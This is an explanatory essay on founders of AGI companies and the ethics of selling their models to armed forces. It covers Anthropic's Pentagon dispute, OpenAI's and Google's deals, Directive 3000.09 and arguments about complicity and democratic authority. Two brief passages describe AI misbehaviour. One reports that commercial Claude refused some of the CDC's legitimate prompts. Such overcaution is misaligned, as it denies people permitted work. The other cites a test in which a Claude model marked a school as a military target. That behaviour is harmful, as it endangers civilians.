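# Founders of human-level AI companies and the ethics of building technology for war

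## The companies, their military customers and the decisions in dispute

Several companies trying to build human-level AI now sell their models to armed forces. Human-level AI, which the companies usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. None of the companies began as an arms maker, and their main products are chatbots and programming tools, but soldiers and intelligence officers use the same models in war. What responsibility does a person who builds a general-purpose technology have for its use in war, and what can that person do about it?

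Four companies matter most here. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and later merged it with another of its AI laboratories to form Google DeepMind. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others started OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded xAI in 2023.

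Some of these founders have more power over military contracts than others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated in person with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025). DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google, so Google's management decides whether to sign defence contracts.

### One model, many uses

Anthropic's Claude is a large language model, a system that learns patterns from very large bodies of text and then answers questions, writes documents and code and, when connected to other software, carries out tasks with little supervision. Because an accountant and a military targeting officer can use the same model, the builder of a general-purpose model can't decide just once whether to take part in military work, as a firm that makes anti-tank missiles can when it knows what its customer will do with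 them.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses. According to Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, the Washington Post reported that US forces also used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran. Identifying a target is different from deciding to strike it, and the figure alone doesn't show how closely officers checked the targets.

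A founder who objects to one of these uses therefore has to write a rule about how the product is used, because there is usually no separate product to withhold. Companies can make special versions, and Anthropic does. The findings of fact in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) illustrate why government customers want them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the government and outside partners to make it usable. But a special version for national security users is still a general model that can do nearly everything the commercial one does.

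It is also hard to control how a model reaches the battlefield. Defence contractors build Claude into products and services that they sell to the government, so turning down a Pentagon contract does not by itself keep the model from the military. A founder would also have to decide what every contractor among the company's customers may do with it.

### How the companies became suppliers

Anthropic's case has the fullest public record, because the company sued the government and the court set out the undisputed facts. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon added Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work. In June 2025 federal authorities approved Claude for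 the most sensitive classes of unclassified government data. Anthropic was a willing supplier in this period, and Amodei takes credit for the first deployment of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) on the government's classified networks.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which buys and promotes AI across the department, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That month it also announced agreements with the same maximum with Google, xAI and OpenAI, which had signed in June. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, so the company's survival probably didn't depend on the Pentagon agreement.

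Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon raised no security objection to either prohibition while it was clearing the company for classified work. The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction.

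### The two disputed uses

Mass domestic surveillance is the bulk collection or analysis of data about a country's own residents without suspicion of any particular person. Amodei argues that much of it is legal in the United States. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little on its own, and until recently nobody had enough staff to combine them all. A capable AI model can automatically combine them into a picture of each person's life for the whole population.

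If Amodei is right about the law, a ban on *unlawful* surveillance does not cover the practice he is worried about. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's order of 5 June on AI in national security, contains such a ban, on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The memorandum also commits agencies to follow the Constitution and privacy law, which constrains them but adds no protection where existing law provides none. Anthropic's own limit protects only Americans, and Amodei supports the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

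A fully autonomous weapon selects and engages targets with no human decision about the particular attack. Amodei objects to using current frontier models for this because, he argues, they are not reliable enough and the necessary oversight does not exist yet. He accepts that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them reliable. Better models and oversight would remove this objection but not his objection to surveillance, which rests mainly on the harm mass surveillance does to a democracy. More capable models make that harm worse.

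Neither limit restricts most of what armed forces do with AI. On their face, both allow a model to propose a thousand targets, as long as people decide which ones to strike.

### From human selection to none

Weapons differ in how much of the decision they leave to a person, and three levels are enough to follow the dispute. The first two names come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive has no separate name for the third level, because its term "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons with or without a supervising operator.

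1. **Semi-autonomous.** A person selects each target, or a specific group such as one formation of tanks, and the weapon does the rest. Many drones in Ukraine fit here, at least as Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) describes them: software takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach. If the pilot has already picked the target, the software is only steering.
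2. **Operator-supervised autonomous.** The weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on US warships is the usual example. In its automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for a sailor to approve each shot.
3. **Autonomous without supervision.** Nobody picks the particular target and nobody stands by to call off the attack. Israel's Harpy comes close. It is a munition that circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives on the source.

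None of these weapons needs a large language model, and Phalanx and Harpy are decades older than the technology. They also attack equipment. Critics are alarmed by the third step with people as the targets, and whether anyone has taken it is disputed. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reported in November 2026 that experts saw no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. In the same week, activists told reporters that armed drones able to strike independently had already been used in some conflicts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

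Part of this disagreement is probably about definitions. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs US lawmakers, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Harpy would likely count under the Pentagon's definition, in which case such weapons have existed for a generation. The rest of the disagreement is about evidence, because it is hard to tell from the ground whether a drone's pilot or its software chose the target.

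The Pentagon expects its targeting systems to become more autonomous. In April 2026 it approved a revised doctrine on how US forces choose targets. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that a human currently initiates each action, but it describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine and the official's statement can both be true, since the passages on autonomy come from a chapter about the future and the official was speaking of the present.

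### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive is the main US rule on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It mainly requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define that phrase. The judgment concerns the use of force in general and need not come at the moment of each attack, so a commander who decides to release a weapon into a given area for a given period may have exercised it.

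Even an army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements got the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy wrong, saying publicly in 2021 that it required a human to authorise each engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls him "simply wrong".

The second requirement is senior review. Three of the department's highest officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both panels; the third seat passes from the under secretary for research to the one for acquisition. At the first review they check that:

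- the design allows for human judgment;
- the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intends, and will otherwise break off or ask an operator;
- the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target;
- a testing plan and a preliminary legal review exist.

At the second, they look for demonstrated results, including tests under realistic conditions and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the system if it behaves in unintended ways.

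Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, whatever their target. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles and fire only at equipment, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. Autonomous weapons that attack people are not exempt, even if an operator supervises them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

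The directive does not ban any class of weapon. It permits a fully autonomous weapon that kills people if the officials sign and the lawyers find it consistent with the law of war. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, concluded that the 2023 rewrite imposed no major new limits on development and mostly made the procedure easier to follow. Outsiders cannot tell how strict the procedure is in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

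The directive excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapon systems, and both gaps matter for companies that sell general models. A language model that sorts intelligence and drafts a target list is arguably not a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon in its own right, and acknowledges that this would require a new definition. The directive also does not cover surveillance.

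The text is also due to change, because NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days, by early September 2026, and a review every year after that. The government had published no new version by late September, according to Tan (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua based on a Washington Post story.

An earlier Pentagon memorandum, of January 2026, probably did not drop the human-judgment requirement, although Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* contends that it "apparently" did. The White House would hardly have ordered an update to the directive in June if its core requirement were already gone. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* concludes more cautiously that the January order implied a reassessment of existing restraints.

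### Three courses open to a founder

A founder can refuse to supply armed forces. A thorough refusal means declining defence contracts and forbidding contractors to build the model into military products.

A founder can supply the military but limit how it uses the technology, as Anthropic did. Amodei was willing to support almost everything the Pentagon does, but named two uses, or red lines, that the company would not permit. He conceded that the Pentagon "makes military decisions" and offered to help it move to another supplier if it did not accept the terms.

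A founder can also supply the military with technology for any lawful use, which leaves legislators, courts and the military itself to set the limits. Human Rights Watch reports that OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" wording. The argument for this approach is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights. But on autonomous weapons, the founder is relying largely on Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon can waive the directive's review in an emergency and rewrite its other rules without a vote in Congress.

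A company's options depend partly on its customer. The memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on January 9 put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. As worded, the clause rules out the middle course of selling to the military with further limits on use. Anthropic refused to accept it, which led the department to designate the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. The rule may have been less rigid than it looked. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, right after acting against Anthropic, the department was still pursuing a contract with the company and describing the two sides as "very close".

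## Founders' reasons for supplying or refusing armed forces

Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral all run companies or laboratories that have agreed to supply armed forces. None of the five refuses military work outright, but they disagree about which limits a supplier should place on military use and who should set them.

Amodei wants to keep almost all of Anthropic's business with the Pentagon. In February 2026 he told CBS News that Anthropic accepted 98 or 99 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted to do, according to The Singju Post's (2026) transcript. The Pentagon still excludes the company. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports, and Anthropic has asked for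 a rehearing.

Altman reached an agreement with the Pentagon the day after Amodei published his refusal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract otherwise permits use for all lawful purposes. OpenAI repeated the three red lines in July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

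Google agreed in late April to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. Musk's xAI had accepted the same terms earlier in the year, according to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. Musk's reasons cannot be inferred from those terms. Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders, has been at Microsoft since 2024, so he too works under a larger company's management.

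Mistral has contracts with the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces, and defence brings in 10 to 15 per cent of its revenue (AFP, *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used*, 2026). On the day in May when Mensch explained his position to AFP, Mistral also announced that it was now working towards AGI.

| Founder | What the company agreed or offers to supply | Who sets the limits |
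|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Nearly all military uses, though the Pentagon now excludes the company | The company, for two uses, until Congress legislates |
| Altman, OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with three exceptions | Elected government, but the company keeps its exceptions |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Any lawful purpose, under Google's contract | Google, by weighing benefits against harm |
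| Musk, xAI | The same terms as Google | The law, under xAI's contract |
| Mensch, Mistral | Software for three countries' armed forces | The customer; Mistral only chooses its customers |

### Democracies need the best tools

Amodei opens his statement on the dispute by affirming the "existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies". He thinks these countries could lose to China or Russia without the best AI. He also calls the partly autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine vital to defending democracy.

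Hassabis later came to a similar view. In an April 2025 interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked whether he had compromised on the promise that Google would keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. Hassabis said he had not. He argued that the world had become more dangerous and that "we can't take for granted anymore democratic values are going to win out". He thought Google had a moral duty to help with cyber defence and biosecurity because it was the best in the world at them.

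A country under attack needs to read its intelligence quickly, and it is hard to see what a founder achieves by withholding a tool that helps. This is a good argument for supplying some tools, but it doesn't show that every use helps. Hassabis accepts this in principle. He said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that the benefits "have to substantially outweigh the risks of harm". Google has since signed a contract for any lawful purpose, which leaves the Pentagon to weigh particular uses.

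A CBS interviewer asked Amodei why he would keep his two red lines when adversaries did not hold back. He answered that domestic surveillance does nothing to help the United States catch up with anyone. He added that a country does not commit war crimes because its enemies do, but said he was not equating the two. On fully autonomous weapons, he conceded, "I actually am concerned that we may need to keep up." The reasoning that led Amodei to sell to the Pentagon could therefore also lead him to drop his limit on these weapons if China or Russia fielded them first and they worked.

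The argument also assumes that the customer is a democracy and will keep acting like one. OpenAI concedes in its July 2026 principles for national security work that giving powerful AI to any government risks concentrating power. The company also expects to work with some allies that "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". Strategic alignment may count in their favour but should not by itself decide whether to work with them. A supplier that makes such exceptions is partly defending an alliance, which may be a sound aim but is different from defending democracy.

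The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. He resigned after learning late in 1944 that the Germans had given up. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that other scientists had shared his worry but stayed, some because they were curious whether the bomb would work and some for the sake of their careers.

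Rotblat could leave because of one fact about the enemy. Rivalry with China has no comparable end point, so a founder who cites it as his reason for supplying armed forces may never see that reason expire. He could still say in advance what would make him stop. OpenAI comes closest to doing this. It warns in its principles that "sustained or systemic misalignment" with a partner may lead it to narrow, suspend or end the work, but it does not say how much misalignment that would take.

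### A careful supplier is better than a careless one

OpenAI claims that its Pentagon agreement has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. It keeps control of its safety stack (the training, filters and monitoring in and around a model), runs the model only in the cloud and has its own security-cleared engineers work alongside government staff. It says other laboratories have cut back their technical safeguards and rely mainly on usage policies, the written terms on what a customer may do with a model. If that is right, buying from OpenAI is better for both the Pentagon and the people it might harm. But OpenAI does not name these laboratories or give evidence about them, and it published the claim while defending its deal.

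There is some evidence that a willing supplier can bargain. Three days after reaching the agreement, OpenAI announced an added clause against deliberately tracking Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers, the practice Amodei had complained about. The Pentagon had agreed to address the subject, though whether the clause would stop the practice depends on how the government interprets "deliberate".

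Hassabis's version of the argument concerns influence inside a company. He told his biographer that he wanted a seat at the table so that he could help decide when a safety issue came up. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026, quotes him in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* and thinks the seat was worth very little. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms for a Pentagon deal and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. They never got back to Turner. A few weeks later Google signed a deal that, according to Turner, contained no binding concession to the employees who had raised ethical concerns.

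Turner responds to people who stay at the company in order to steer it by asking, "What steering?" He asks when insiders would ever win a binding provision if they could not win one in the clearest case they were likely to meet. He adds that when people stay after the company has crossed the line they had drawn most clearly, everyone they negotiate with learns to take their next commitment less seriously.

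Turner grants that Hassabis may have averted something worse. Nobody outside Google can compare the contract with the one it would have signed without him, and Turner relies on reports for some of the terms. Still, Turner's disappointment seems fair, since he had expected Hassabis's influence inside Google to produce more than terms "near the floor" of what Turner imagined possible. His evidence counts mostly against founders who have sold their companies, since Altman and Amodei negotiate their own contracts and can walk away from them.

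Bernard Williams, an English philosopher, described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but badly needs work, is offered a job researching them. If he turns it down, the job will go to a chemist who has no scruples and will push the research harder. Someone who judges only by outcomes would tell George to take the job. Williams objected that George would then have to treat his deepest convictions as just one more consideration, to be set aside whenever someone worse would do the job instead. People the weapons might kill could reply that George's convictions matter less to them than how fast the research goes.

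### The replacement argument, with numbers

The replacement argument is that refusing to supply armed forces changes little because a rival will supply them instead. Hassabis gives a version that doesn't depend on a particular rival. Once a capable model is open source, he told Perrigo, "the whole world can use it for anything". Amodei uses the availability of other suppliers to defend his limits, since the government can hire another contractor if it dislikes Anthropic's terms. His offer to help with the handover was considerate towards the troops, but a smoother handover also means that refusal prevents less of whatever harm he was worried about.

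How much does refusal prevent? It depends on a few quantities, which a calculation with invented numbers can separate. Suppose that unrestricted supply would cause harm H = 100, in arbitrary units. Let r be the chance that a rival supplies if the founder refuses. Let q be the share of the harm that refusal avoids even then, because the rival is later or less capable. With probability 1 − r nobody steps in and refusal avoids all the harm. With probability r somebody does, and refusal avoids only the share q:

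**Harm avoided by refusing = H × [(1 − r) + r × q]**

Now suppose the founder supplies with limits. Let m be the share of the harm that the limits cover, and p the chance that they hold:

**Harm avoided by limits = H × m × p**

| Invented case | r | q | m | p | Refusal avoids | Limits avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival is likely | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 19 | 12.5 |
| A rival is almost certain and nearly as good | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 9.75 | 12.5 |
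| A rival is likely and its system does 20% more harm | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −8 | 12.5 |

In the top row, refusal ranks higher even though a rival steps in nine times out of ten. The 10% chance that no rival steps in contributes 10 points, and the rival's delay or weakness adds 9. If the rival were slightly more likely to step in and slightly better, the ranking would reverse. In the bottom row, refusal makes things worse, which OpenAI in effect claims when it describes its competitors' safeguards.

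The result depends just as much on whether the limits hold. Supplying with limits would match refusal in the top row if the limits had a 76 per cent chance of holding, and in the middle row if they had a 39 per cent chance. A founder who supplies with limits therefore needs to know a good deal about enforcement before he can say he chose the less harmful course.

The events of 2026 suggest that when one company refuses to supply the military, another is likely to take its place, at least for general-purpose models on classified networks. OpenAI signed within a day of Amodei's refusal, and Google and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms by the end of April. But losing Claude probably still set the military back. Amodei told CBS that uniformed officers had warned him the loss would set them back six to twelve months, maybe longer. He was reporting private conversations, and a seller has an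 interest in seeming indispensable. If the officers were right, though, Anthropic's exclusion delayed harmful uses along with useful ones.

Anthropic's case also shows that offering limits can have about the same effect on harm as refusing, if the customer then goes elsewhere. Amodei offered limits, and the Pentagon turned to his competitors.

The calculation counts no benefits, so it omits the lives that a better-defended country saves. It also treats r as fixed, though one company's refusal could make it easier for the next to refuse. Google's staff hoped for this effect when more than 100 of them urged Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to refuse any deal that crossed basic red lines, according to Transformer. Google signed anyway, which is one piece of evidence that the precedent was weak. The calculation also leaves out integrity in Williams's sense, which no one has a convincing way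 to weigh against deaths.

In a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the general excuse that one person's act makes no difference. In his best-known example, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, yet every bowl ends up empty. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm, even though no victim could detect it. The example fits a military that buys a little from several AI companies, each of which can truthfully say that its share was small. It fits less well when another supplier would replace a founder who refused, because the harm would then be the same either way.

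### A maker shares the blame for foreseeable misuse

About 600 Google employees signed a letter in April 2026 asking their chief executive to keep the company's AI out of classified military work. They wrote that their closeness to the technology "creates a responsibility to highlight and prevent its most unethical and dangerous uses", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). Amodei applied the same idea to selling the technology when he told CBS that Anthropic did not want to sell something that could get its own side or innocent people killed.

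Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked in humanitarian medicine, and the philosopher Robert Goodin analyze this kind of blame in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They argue that a person is complicit when he contributes to someone else's wrongdoing and knows, or should know, that he is doing so. Complicity increases with the gravity of the wrong, the importance of the contribution, and how much the contributor knew and shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Lepora and Goodin also hold that a complicit act can be right overall, as when aid workers feed a refugee camp that armed killers control.

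This weakens the founders' use of the careful supplier's defence but does not defeat it. Altman could be right that less harm results if he supplies the Pentagon than if a rival does, and he would still carry some of the blame for a wrongful strike in which his model played a part. Likewise, if an officer attacks the wrong building from a list that Claude helped draw up, the attack falls within the uses Amodei permits, and Anthropic contributed to it.

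Mensch rejects most of this. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he told AFP, and he asked who his company was to tell soldiers what they may do. The CBS interviewer made a similar point to Amodei, saying that Boeing builds aircraft for the military and does not tell it where to fly them. A trained officer's free choice comes between the maker's work and any death, and most people think this shifts much of the responsibility from the maker to the officer.

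Amodei replied that generals understand aircraft well because aircraft have been around for a long time, whereas AI is new and changes quickly, so for now its builders are better placed to judge what a model can do reliably. This argument supports warning customers, since a manufacturer should disclose a defect it knows of, and Anthropic knows more about Claude's failures than any military officer does. It less clearly justifies a prohibition, because a customer who has heard the warning may decide to take the risk. However, the civilians near the target have not agreed to that risk, and the danger to them is foreseeable. In a November 2026 test by the evaluation firm Vals AI, one Claude model marked a school as a military target in 69 per cent of its answers, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*.

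Mensch concedes that his company's responsibility is "to choose who we work with". That choice matters only because of what the customer will do with the product, so in accepting responsibility for it, he accepts some responsibility for foreseeable use. His disagreement with Amodei is about how much responsibility a company has for that use.

It may be hard to say who is responsible for a modern strike, because one company trains the model, a contractor builds it into a targeting product, an analyst runs the query and an officer approves the result. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials, called this the problem of many hands. He preferred to ask what each person contributed and could have foreseen, rather than blame whoever is at the top, who often did not know, or the organisation as a whole, which lets every individual off. By that standard a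 founder is responsible for the weaknesses he knew about and the terms he signed, but not for an officer's decision to ignore them.

The Google letter drew the most demanding conclusion, that the only way to guarantee Google is not associated with such harms is to "reject any classified workloads", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. This argument has some merit because a company can't stop misuse it can't see, and OpenAI, which does accept classified work, acknowledges that its view of what happens in highly sensitive settings may be limited. But refusing would guarantee only that Google itself is not associated with the harm, since another supplier could take its place and do the same damage.

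The case for outright refusal comes from employees well below the people who sign the contracts. Founders have come closest to refusing in the rules they set for customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids ordinary customers to design weapons, build targeting software or use Claude for battlefield management, but it lets the company agree to different terms with governments when it judges the safeguards adequate. Anthropic's objection to most weapons work therefore depends on who does it and under what supervision.

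### An elected government should decide how wars are fought

When Altman took questions about his Pentagon deal, he wrote, "I do not believe unelected leaders of private companies should have as much power" as an elected government. In the same answer, reproduced in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*, he added, "But I do think we need to help them." He also thought it unreasonable for the industry to tell the military that AI would decide future conflicts and then decline to help. Mensch likewise told AFP that a defence ministry has "considerably more legitimacy" than a supplier.

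The argument is strong because voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and they have no say in how he changes his mind. A country would have a serious problem if three or four executives decided what its army could do, even if they decided wisely.

Amodei argues that declining to sell something is different from governing, since Anthropic is a private company and the Pentagon was free to use other providers. He told CBS that he would have disagreed with a decision to do so but respected it. Amodei also says that Anthropic has never objected to a particular military operation or tried to restrict its technology case by case. It published two exceptions in advance, and as far as he knew, nobody in the field had ever run into them.

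Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, partly agrees. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't reasonably become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". He argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier means no harm. The appeals court's majority similarly accepted in September that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations, according to Adevărul.

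Thayer has a point that Amodei doesn't address in his free-market answer. If losing Claude really would set the military back by six months or more, Anthropic's terms constrain the military more than an ordinary seller's would. But the Pentagon knew about both exceptions when it brought Claude into its classified systems, so it is in a weak position to call them a veto later.

The defense secretary set the "any lawful use" rule in a memorandum, but Amodei thinks Congress should decide the underlying questions. He told CBS that a permanent argument between a company and the Pentagon was "not tenable in the long term", and that Anthropic was drawing a line only until lawmakers acted. When the interviewer objected that Congress would never catch up with accelerating technology, he replied that it would have to do so only once, because the issues were few. That seems optimistic. Bulk analysis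 of purchased data became a problem because AI became capable of it. Later models will probably create problems that nobody has listed yet, so Anthropic's temporary line could last a long time.

Altman's deference has limits. OpenAI says accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, but in the same document it lists uses it will not support. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI sees its role as helping to inform such decisions, "not make them alone", and supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. Altman and Amodei are closer than their quarrel suggests, since both want Congress to legislate and both keep some limits of their own in the meantime. Of the founders who have explained themselves, only Mensch leaves decisions about use entirely to the customer.

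Democratic authority is also weaker over people who have no vote. Altman said that surveillance of foreigners was the hardest part of the agreement for him to accept. "I still don't like it," he said, but he did not think it was up to him to decide, as quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*. Unlike American voters, foreigners can't vote against the officials who spy on them, and neither OpenAI's surveillance limit nor Anthropic's protects them.

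### Some uses are wrong even when they are legal

Amodei uses this argument against mass domestic surveillance, which he told CBS is "an abuse of the government's authority, even where it's technically legal". On his account, such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI, so the absence of a ban doesn't show what courts and legislators would have wanted. This is a more modest claim than saying he knows better than the law.

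The problem with this argument is that a founder with different politics could also use it, calling border enforcement or nuclear deterrence an abuse that happens to be legal and refusing to supply it. Amodei would presumably reply that he has named only two uses, and that hardly any Americans want their government to spy on them. That reply depends on how widely people share the value, which makes surveillance an easy case.

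Altman partly agrees with Amodei. He pledged that OpenAI would not take part in mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution", according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). That is still a legal reason, and it would give OpenAI no ground to refuse if the Supreme Court held the practice constitutional. OpenAI's written limit similarly rules out domestic monitoring that is "unauthorized or unconstrained", but some authorised, constrained monitoring could still be mass surveillance in Amodei's sense.

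Amodei objects to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models are unreliable. He told CBS that Anthropic is "not categorically against" such weapons. Critics conclude that the objection will no longer apply once the models improve, and that Anthropic would then supply weapons that kill without a human decision. Employees and supporters who take the objection for a permanent moral refusal have misread it. Amodei's statement gives no error rate or test for deciding when a model is reliable enough, so outsiders can't tell how near that point is.

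Amodei also told CBS that he worries about one person or a small group controlling an army of 10 million drones. Human soldiers are expected to use common sense and can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but drones that work perfectly will not refuse, so this concern grows as the weapons become more reliable. He wants a discussion about "who is holding the button and who can say no". Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) likewise connects human involvement in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike, with the protection of democracy. But Amodei treats the problem as one that oversight could solve, and he says that the United States may need such a fleet if its adversaries build one.

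In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for each death. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills people who were surrendering. Neither the programmers nor the commander chose that attack, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less the programmers could have predicted it. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong. Greater accuracy does not answer his objection, because it concerns the deaths that still occur.

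OpenAI's principles contain a possible reply, that the commander is responsible for releasing the weapon. OpenAI requires people to make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other conditions of use, but not to decide every action the system takes. An officer who sets those terms and knows how often the weapon errs has accepted a risk, much as an artillery officer does, and can answer for it. Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought it unfair to hold the officer responsible once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer could neither foresee nor control those choices.

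Directive 3000.09 can also be read as allowing a commander who sets the area and the time to let armed drones pick their own targets. OpenAI says its existing Pentagon contract rules this out, but the wording of its July principles would not. Amodei's limit forbids it as long as he considers the models unreliable and the oversight inadequate.

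## What became of early promises to avoid military work

DeepMind's founders, Google and OpenAI each ruled out some or all military work before armed forces became important customers for their models. By February 2025, Google was selling DeepMind's technology to armed forces and had withdrawn its promise not to build AI for weapons, and OpenAI had deleted its ban on military use. No outsider appears to have had the power to stop these changes.

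### DeepMind's conditions of sale

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, a month after a spree of seven robotics acquisitions. One of those companies, Boston Dynamics, held US military contracts. DeepMind had insisted on an ethics board as part of the deal, and Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, wondered what worried the company so much. TIME reported in 2024 that DeepMind's leaders had also obtained a promise that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes.

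The founders may have given up money for these conditions. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, said in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* that Google's offer was not the best in purely financial terms. He thought DeepMind accepted it partly because of the promised board, though he had not taken part in the talks. One of his fears was an arms race in autonomous weapons.

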